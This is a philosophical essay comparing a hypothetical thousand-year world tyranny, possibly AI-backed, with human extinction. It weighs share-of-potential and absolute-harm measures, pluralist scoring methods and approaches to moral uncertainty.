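Measured by absolute harm, a regime can be worse than extinction even if it ends on a known date. A regime that lasts a century has to destroy 40% of the value of life to be worse, and one that lasts 10,000 years only 0.4%. 80,000 Hours' profile of stable totalitarianism suggests a lasting regime could be as bad as extinction or worse, because millions or billions of people would have very little hope of escape.

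Four percent of a year is about two weeks. To decide whether the thousand-year tyranny passes the test, we can ask whether someone would accept dying two weeks earlier for each year they lived in freedom, or about three years earlier over an 80-year life. Many people would accept this to avoid living in North Korea. Some North Koreans have risked far more by crossing into China, since those the Chinese authorities send back face torture and prison. But many who crossed were escaping hunger as well as the government.

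Whether the world tyranny is worse than extinction depends mostly on how bad life is for the 99.6% of people outside its prison camps. If it kept the other 0.4% in camps, as North Korea appeared to in 2014, prisoners would spend a total of 3.2 × 10¹⁰ life-years there over the thousand years. Counting each of those years as a total loss gives a tenth of the harm of extinction. Counting each as three times as bad as a lost year, because the prisoners are tortured, still gives less than a third.

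### Who chooses the weights

No experiment can measure how bad it is to have no vote, and it is hard to get reliable answers from people who have lived under tyranny. Those who escape may have suffered more than most, or hated the regime more. Those who stay can't speak freely, and in North Korea the state has taught them from childhood to revere its leader. Someone living under tyranny who reports being content may mean it, may be hiding their discontent, or may be unable to imagine a different life.

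An evaluator could also count the same harm twice. Surveillance is bad partly because it makes people afraid, and fear is bad partly because people know about the camps. Giving separate weights to surveillance, fear and the threat of prison, then adding them up, could exaggerate how bad an ordinary day is.

Another problem is how to weight the worst treatment. On the health economists' scale, nothing is worse than death, so a year of torture can't count for more than a year of life lost. A measure of tyranny needs weights above 1, but these have no natural upper limit. An evaluator who gave torture a high enough weight could make a few thousand victims outweigh everything else the regime does.

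Even so, disagreement about weights is small compared with disagreement about the size of the future. If one evaluator sets d at 0.05 and another at 3, their results differ by a factor of 60, whereas Bostrom's smallest and largest estimates of humanity's future differ by a factor of 10³⁶. Evaluators can also narrow their disagreement about weights by learning more about how people live under the regime.

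The choice of baseline matters as much as the weights. Heuveline had to imagine a Cambodia without the Khmer Rouge, and anyone assessing AI-backed rule has to imagine the world without the takeover. Suppose the regime's subjects are richer than today's billionaires and free from most diseases. The regime might seem harmless compared with life today, but still do a great deal of harm compared with a free society that had the same AI. The second comparison is fairer because the takeover did not produce the wealth and should get no credit for it.

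We could also count only the bad things, so that good medicine could never cancel out torture. This would reflect the important fact that a man in a cell gains nothing from his neighbour's long life. But it would show no harm from a regime that wasted most of what people could have had while leaving them fairly comfortable.

### Adding people up again

Measuring only the harm to people living under a tyranny still requires adding up harms across different people, so the objections to doing that still apply, though on a smaller scale. Suppose constant surveillance makes each year 0.1% worse for 8 billion people. The total loss is equivalent to 8 million life-years a year, the same as from murdering 200,000 people a year who each had 40 years left. If the regime removed its cameras and murdered 150,000 such people a year instead, that would count as an improvement.

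Almost nobody would accept that trade. One remedy is to report deaths, prison-years, and years under surveillance separately instead of combining them into a single total. The official reading the report can then see that the second regime kills people, but still has to decide what to do when one regime is worse in some respects and better in others.

People can also use large totals to belittle victims. The ten-year regime's total is 0.006% of the life-years in the thousand-year case. Quoting that figure to one of its survivors could be just as callous as quoting a share of the future to a survivor of the longer regime. An absolute total does not shrink when the future gets longer, but it can still look tiny beside a bigger atrocity.

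The measure does make it much harder for the founders to argue that a tyranny is worth accepting for safety. If only people who actually live count, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves an average of 3.2 × 10⁹ life-years. For that to justify a thousand years of tyranny, a year under the regime would have to be no worse than losing three and a half hours of life.

### How little extinction weighs

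The same calculation that avoids trivializing the tyranny's victims makes extinction seem minor. If extinction took 40 years from each living person, the total loss would be 3.2 × 10¹¹ life-years. A thousand-year tyranny would do as much harm if it made life worthless for a constant population of 320 million, slightly fewer people than live in the United States. Most people would think extinction far worse, and not only because of the years that living people would lose.

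The 4% result looks even stranger if someone has to choose between the two outcomes. If a year under the tyranny is worth 90% of a good year, the table shows that the tyranny does two and a half times as much harm as extinction. But everyone alive at the takeover would rather keep 90% of the value of their remaining years than die, and nearly everyone born later would be glad to exist. It would be absurd to kill 8 billion people to spare them and their descendants from lives they would want to live.

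The calculation goes wrong here because it compares both outcomes with a free future. The tyranny leaves about 108 billion people 10% short of that future, while extinction deprives only 8 billion people of it, because nobody else is ever born. These figures measure how much each disaster takes from the people it affects, but they do not determine which to choose when those are the only two options. In that case, if only people who actually live count, the tyranny is the worse option only if life under it is worse than nothing, and being 4% worse than freedom is not enough.

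Counting lives that never begin would avoid the absurd choice and give extinction the weight most people think it deserves. But the tyranny's victims would then count for almost nothing compared with extinction, as they do on the share measure.

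## Pluralist ways of combining the two measures

The share measure makes the thousand-year tyranny look tiny beside extinction, while a measure of absolute harm can make the tyranny look worse. Pluralists, who think there are several kinds of moral reason that do not reduce to one, would expect this. A tyranny can hurt the people living under it, treat them unjustly and deprive later generations of a good future, and each of these harms can occur without the others. A kind dictator dominates people without making them miserable, and painless extinction destroys the future though nobody is oppressed. The thousand-year tyranny ruins 108 billion lives but takes away very little of the future. Pluralists object that no single fraction can represent all of these harms, even if everyone agreed on the size of the future.

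### Several reasons for the same priority

Some longtermists already accept several kinds of reason for preventing an existential catastrophe. In a 2020 interview about *The Precipice*, Ord gave five. Such a catastrophe would be terrible for the people alive at the time, destroy a vast future, and betray the earlier generations who built what we have inherited. It would also show that humanity is reckless and impatient, and it might extinguish the only intelligent life in the universe. Ord said that the future moves him most, but that multiplying a tiny chance by a huge number of future people always seemed to him "a bit like a trick". He added that nobody has to accept all five.

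Only some of these considerations apply to a tyranny that ends. The harm to people alive at the time counts in full, but intelligent life survives, so its rarity is irrelevant. The appeal to humanity's character is harder to apply. Sandberg (2025) argues in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* that a whole civilization could have virtues that do not simply reflect those of its members. If so, a humanity that put up with tyranny for a thousand years might lack compassion or courage. But this criticism also applies to the victims, who are part of humanity.

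Bostrom also looks beyond utilitarianism in his 2013 paper. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, which includes making society "more just, more rewarding, and more peaceful". The tyranny would set that project back by a thousand years even if humanity later recovered. Bostrom then considers the view that informed democratic deliberation should determine public policy, an ideal that a dictatorship would violate from its first day. However, he uses both views only to support preventing existential catastrophes.

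Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours comes closer to what a pluralist wants. Hadshar puts "a fair bit of weight" on the common-sense judgment that handing the future to a few people is clearly wrong, and describes the more specific arguments as "more brittle". The profile then discusses tyranny, injustice, the loss of diverse ways of life and the loss of moral reflection separately, without combining them into a score. The common-sense judgment applies as soon as a small group takes over, however long its rule lasts, but a funder can't work out from it alone how much to spend on preventing a takeover.

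Changing how people rank a tyranny that is not an existential catastrophe requires a way to use both the share of humanity's potential it destroys and the absolute harm it does. Having several reasons to prevent existential catastrophe does not change that ranking.

### Adding the totals

Life-years can measure both the lost future and the harm to victims, so an evaluator could add the two measures together. On Bostrom's Earth-only total, extinction destroys 10¹⁸ life-years, while the tyranny destroys 8 × 10¹² if life under it is worth nothing. The future's total already includes those 8 × 10¹² years. Counting them again as harm to victims doubles the tyranny's loss to 1.6 × 10¹³, which is still a very small fraction of the loss from extinction.

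A pluralist might say that harm to people who actually live is a graver kind of loss and multiply it by some factor, m. Extinction also takes 3.2 × 10¹¹ life-years from people already alive, so the tyranny is as bad as extinction when, roughly,

m × 8 × 10¹² = 10¹⁸ + m × 3.2 × 10¹¹,

which makes m about 130,000. At that rate, sparing one person a single worthless year under the regime would justify preventing about 1,600 happy 80-year lives from ever beginning. If humans could settle the reachable universe, m would have to be about 10²¹. The weight of a victim's suffering would then depend on how many stars humans can reach.

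### Capping each score

Another method stops either kind of loss from growing without limit. One possible formula is

score = b × share + (1 − b) × H / (H + K),

where H is the number of life-years people live under oppression, K is a constant, and b is the weight on the future, between 0 and 1. The fraction H / (H + K) is 0 when there is no oppression, reaches one half when H equals K, and never quite reaches 1. If K is 10⁹, the halfway point is the number of life-years that 25 million North Koreans live in 40 years.

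| Regime | H | H / (H + K) if K = 10⁹ | H / (H + K) if K = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million people for ten years | 5 × 10⁸ | 0.33 | 0.0005 |
| 8 billion people for ten years | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 0.988 | 0.07 |
| 8 billion people for a thousand years | 8 × 10¹² | 0.9999 | 0.89 |
| 8 billion people for a million years | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.9999999 | 0.9999 |

With K at 10⁹, the thousand-year tyranny gets almost the highest possible harm score, however long the future is. But the formula gives very large tyrannies nearly the same score. Cutting the world tyranny from a thousand years to ten would remove 99% of the oppression but lower the harm score by only 0.012. Preventing the ten-year national regime would lower it by 0.33, so a funder following the formula would value preventing that regime about 27 times as much. Raising K to 10¹² corrects this, but the national regime then scores 0.0005, which is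 even less than the thousand-year tyranny's share of a million-year future.

The choice of b matters just as much. Painless extinction involves no oppression, so it scores b, while the thousand-year tyranny scores about 1 − b. Extinction is worse only if b is above one half. If H also includes the years people lose by dying, extinction scores almost 1 on harm as well, and is worse than the tyranny unless b is below about 0.3%.

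The result also depends on what counts as one regime. If an evaluator scores the thousand-year tyranny as a hundred separate ten-year regimes, its total harm score rises from about 1 to almost 99. Adding up all the oppression in the world before applying the formula would avoid this, but each victim would then count for less because so many others are oppressed. 80,000 Hours reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. If that counts as oppression, a decade of it amounts to 6 × 10¹⁰ life-years. Adding the ten-year national regime, with its 50 million subjects, would then raise the harm score by about 0.0001 instead of 0.33. Making victims count for less for this reason is no better than doing so because so many later people are happy.

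Some theories of population ethics put a similar cap on the value of extra happy lives, so that each adds less than the one before. This cap may not stop a huge future from outweighing everything else. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that if our choices leave a large enough population unaffected, many of these theories rank our options much as a simple sum would. The unaffected population includes past humans and animals, and Tarsney and Thomas argue that it is far larger than the number of people now alive.

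### A threshold of harm

A pluralist could instead treat every tyranny above some level of harm as a top-level catastrophe, alongside extinction. One precedent is a definition Ord mentions, which counts a disaster as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 10% of the people on Earth. The Black Death may have met that threshold, but the 1918 flu, which killed only a few percent, did not.

A threshold of 10⁹ life-years would include the thousand-year tyranny and North Korea, but not the ten-year national regime. It would stop a foundation that funds only work on top-level catastrophes from rejecting work against a terrible regime on the grounds that the regime might end. A threshold based on a percentage of humanity would be less useful. Between a fifth and a quarter of Cambodians died under the Khmer Rouge, but they made up only about 0.05% of the world's population.

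The threshold works much less well as a decision rule. Suppose we amend Maxipok so that a tyranny above the threshold no longer counts as an OK outcome. The rule would then reject the founders' offer of a thousand-year regime in return for a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk. But it would also reject the offer if the chance of extinction without the regime were 99%, because a 1% chance of an OK outcome is better than none. People whose lives under the regime would be worth living might well prefer to accept.

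The rule would also give no reason to end the tyranny sooner. A regime that rules 8 billion people passes 10⁹ life-years in about six weeks, and the remaining 999 years would not change its classification.

### Two scores side by side

The remaining method is to report both scores in one table without merging them. A reader could then see that the thousand-year tyranny does more harm to people who actually live and that extinction destroys far more of the future.

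This method ranks the thousand-year tyranny as worse than the ten-year national regime because it is worse on both scores. But when each disaster is worse on one score, as with the tyranny and extinction, the method gives no ranking, and an official who has to choose may rely on a hunch that nobody can check. The two scores also miss the injustice of a benevolent dictatorship, so the table needs another column for the number of people without political power. Each added column makes it less likely that the method can rank two disasters, since one must be worse than the other in every column.

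This is still the best of the four methods for describing a tyranny, because it shows both losses without needing an exchange rate between them that nobody can defend. But it is incomplete as a way of making decisions.

The philosopher Ruth Chang's account of comparison makes this incompleteness less troubling. She argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that we can compare them even though neither is better and they are not equal. Suppose one plan would certainly spare ten million people a ruined life under tyranny, while another would cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the second plan saves ten million lives on average, so someone who adds up lives would call the plans equal. If they were equal, changing the first plan to spare one more person would make it better, but many people would find the choice just as hard as before.

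If the plans are on a par, a funder can reasonably choose either to help the tyranny's victims or to reduce extinction risk, and neither choice would be short-sighted or fanatical. Chang thinks people can settle such choices by committing to one of the values involved.

Critics suspect that apparent parity is often just vagueness or ignorance. A series of switches between options on a par can also leave a funder with a plainly worse plan than the one she started with. She might switch from a plan that spares ten million people to the extinction plan, and later from that to one that spares 9,999,999. A lasting commitment would prevent this, but parity does not require anyone to commit to the victims.

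### Uncertainty between moral theories

A funder might think that only one of these ways of valuing outcomes is correct but be unsure which. Bostrom argues that if an event might be bad and is certainly not good, we have some reason to prevent it. That gives nearly everyone a reason to prevent the thousand-year tyranny, but it doesn't help a funder who must choose between preventing the tyranny and preventing extinction.

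For such conflicts, many philosophers favour weighting each theory's assessment by one's credence in it, meaning how likely one thinks it is to be true. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show how this can let one theory dominate. In their example, humanity expects to last a million years, with 7 billion people born each century, and everyone now alive can give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. A theory that adds up all well-being favours the sacrifice, while a theory that counts only existing people opposes it. The stakes are 99 times as high on the first theory, so it prevails if our credence in it is more than about 1% of our credence in the other. In a similar example about settling other planets, a ratio of about one to 100 million is enough.

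The same thing happens in the running example. Suppose a funder can cut the probability of either extinction or the thousand-year tyranny by the same amount, and is unsure between a theory that counts every possible life and one that counts only harm to people who actually live. On the Earth-only total, about 130,000 times as much is at stake under the first theory, assuming a good year is worth the same on both. A funder who was 99.99% sure of the second theory would still have to put extinction first.

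Greaves and Ord sympathize somewhat with readers who reject the method because of such results. One remedy is to limit how much can be at stake on any theory. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, replies that someone who is truly uncertain cannot rule out theories on which value has no limit, and one such theory may be enough to dominate the others. Another remedy is to rescale the theories so that those we find equally likely have equal influence. Baker objects that this makes the method insensitive to stakes, since a theory on which little ever matters would count as much as one on which a great deal does.

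A moral parliament avoids comparing stakes across theories. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. Bostrom (2009) introduced the idea as "a kind of metaphor". Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest that the delegates should bargain as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Because the delegates believe in the lottery, even a large majority has a reason to compromise.

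In a parliament of 100 delegates, 60 might want to maximize total value and 40 to forbid tyranny. The founders' regime would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction, while laboratory checks and disease monitoring would remove 99% of that risk. If the 60 vote for the regime, they expect it to have a 60% chance of winning. Compared with a unanimous vote for the checks, this reduces the risk of extinction by only another 0.006 percentage points. The 40 can therefore win them over to the checks by supporting some other measure that reduces the risk by more than that. The 40 represent the victims but have no veto, so if they have nothing to offer, the regime wins by 60 votes to 40.

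The parliament can also have cyclic preferences. With three equally likely theories, it might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Newberry and Ord note that considering all of a person's decisions at once would solve this, but nobody could work through them all. They think some inconsistency of this kind is almost unavoidable if no one theory is allowed to dominate.

A simpler approach is to divide the budget. A foundation with 70% credence in a theory that puts extinction first and 30% in one that puts tyranny first could spend 70% of its money on preventing extinction and 30% on preventing tyranny. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find this attractive for donations but point out that it cannot settle an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley. Whether to set up a world government is also an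 all-or-nothing choice.

Dividing the money can also waste it. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a donor gives half to a project that leads to two extra births and half to one that prevents two, so the gifts cancel out. A foundation that paid for both a worldwide surveillance system and a campaign to abolish it would have the same problem. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that the theories' imaginary representatives instead bargain to find a project that both sides value. Auditing AI systems for hidden goals may be one such project. According to 80,000 Hours, auditing makes it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with the audited systems' goals, which reduces the risk of both human and AI takeovers.

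### Ranking priorities without belittling harms

A longtermist can reply that a funder has limited money and staff, so someone has to rank the disasters. Bostrom defends Maxipok partly on the grounds that altruism is scarce. On this view, a pluralist who refuses to merge the scores still ranks disasters whenever she chooses a project, but hides the weights she uses.

A pluralist can accept that priorities need a ranking but deny that the ranking shows how bad each harm is. A project's priority also depends on its cost, its chance of success and how many people are already working on the problem. 80,000 Hours considers extreme power concentration one of the world's most pressing problems, but advises most people to keep it in mind for now rather than work on it directly, because the field is new and badly executed efforts could backfire. That advice does not imply that life under a dictator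 would be tolerable.

This answer is less complete when the costs and the chances of success are the same. A funder who chooses to prevent extinction in that case judges that she has more reason to prevent it than to prevent the tyranny. But her reason can be the loss of the future, and she can still think that the tyranny would be the worse thing to do to anyone. If her foundation publishes only the final ranking, readers will not know that she thinks so.
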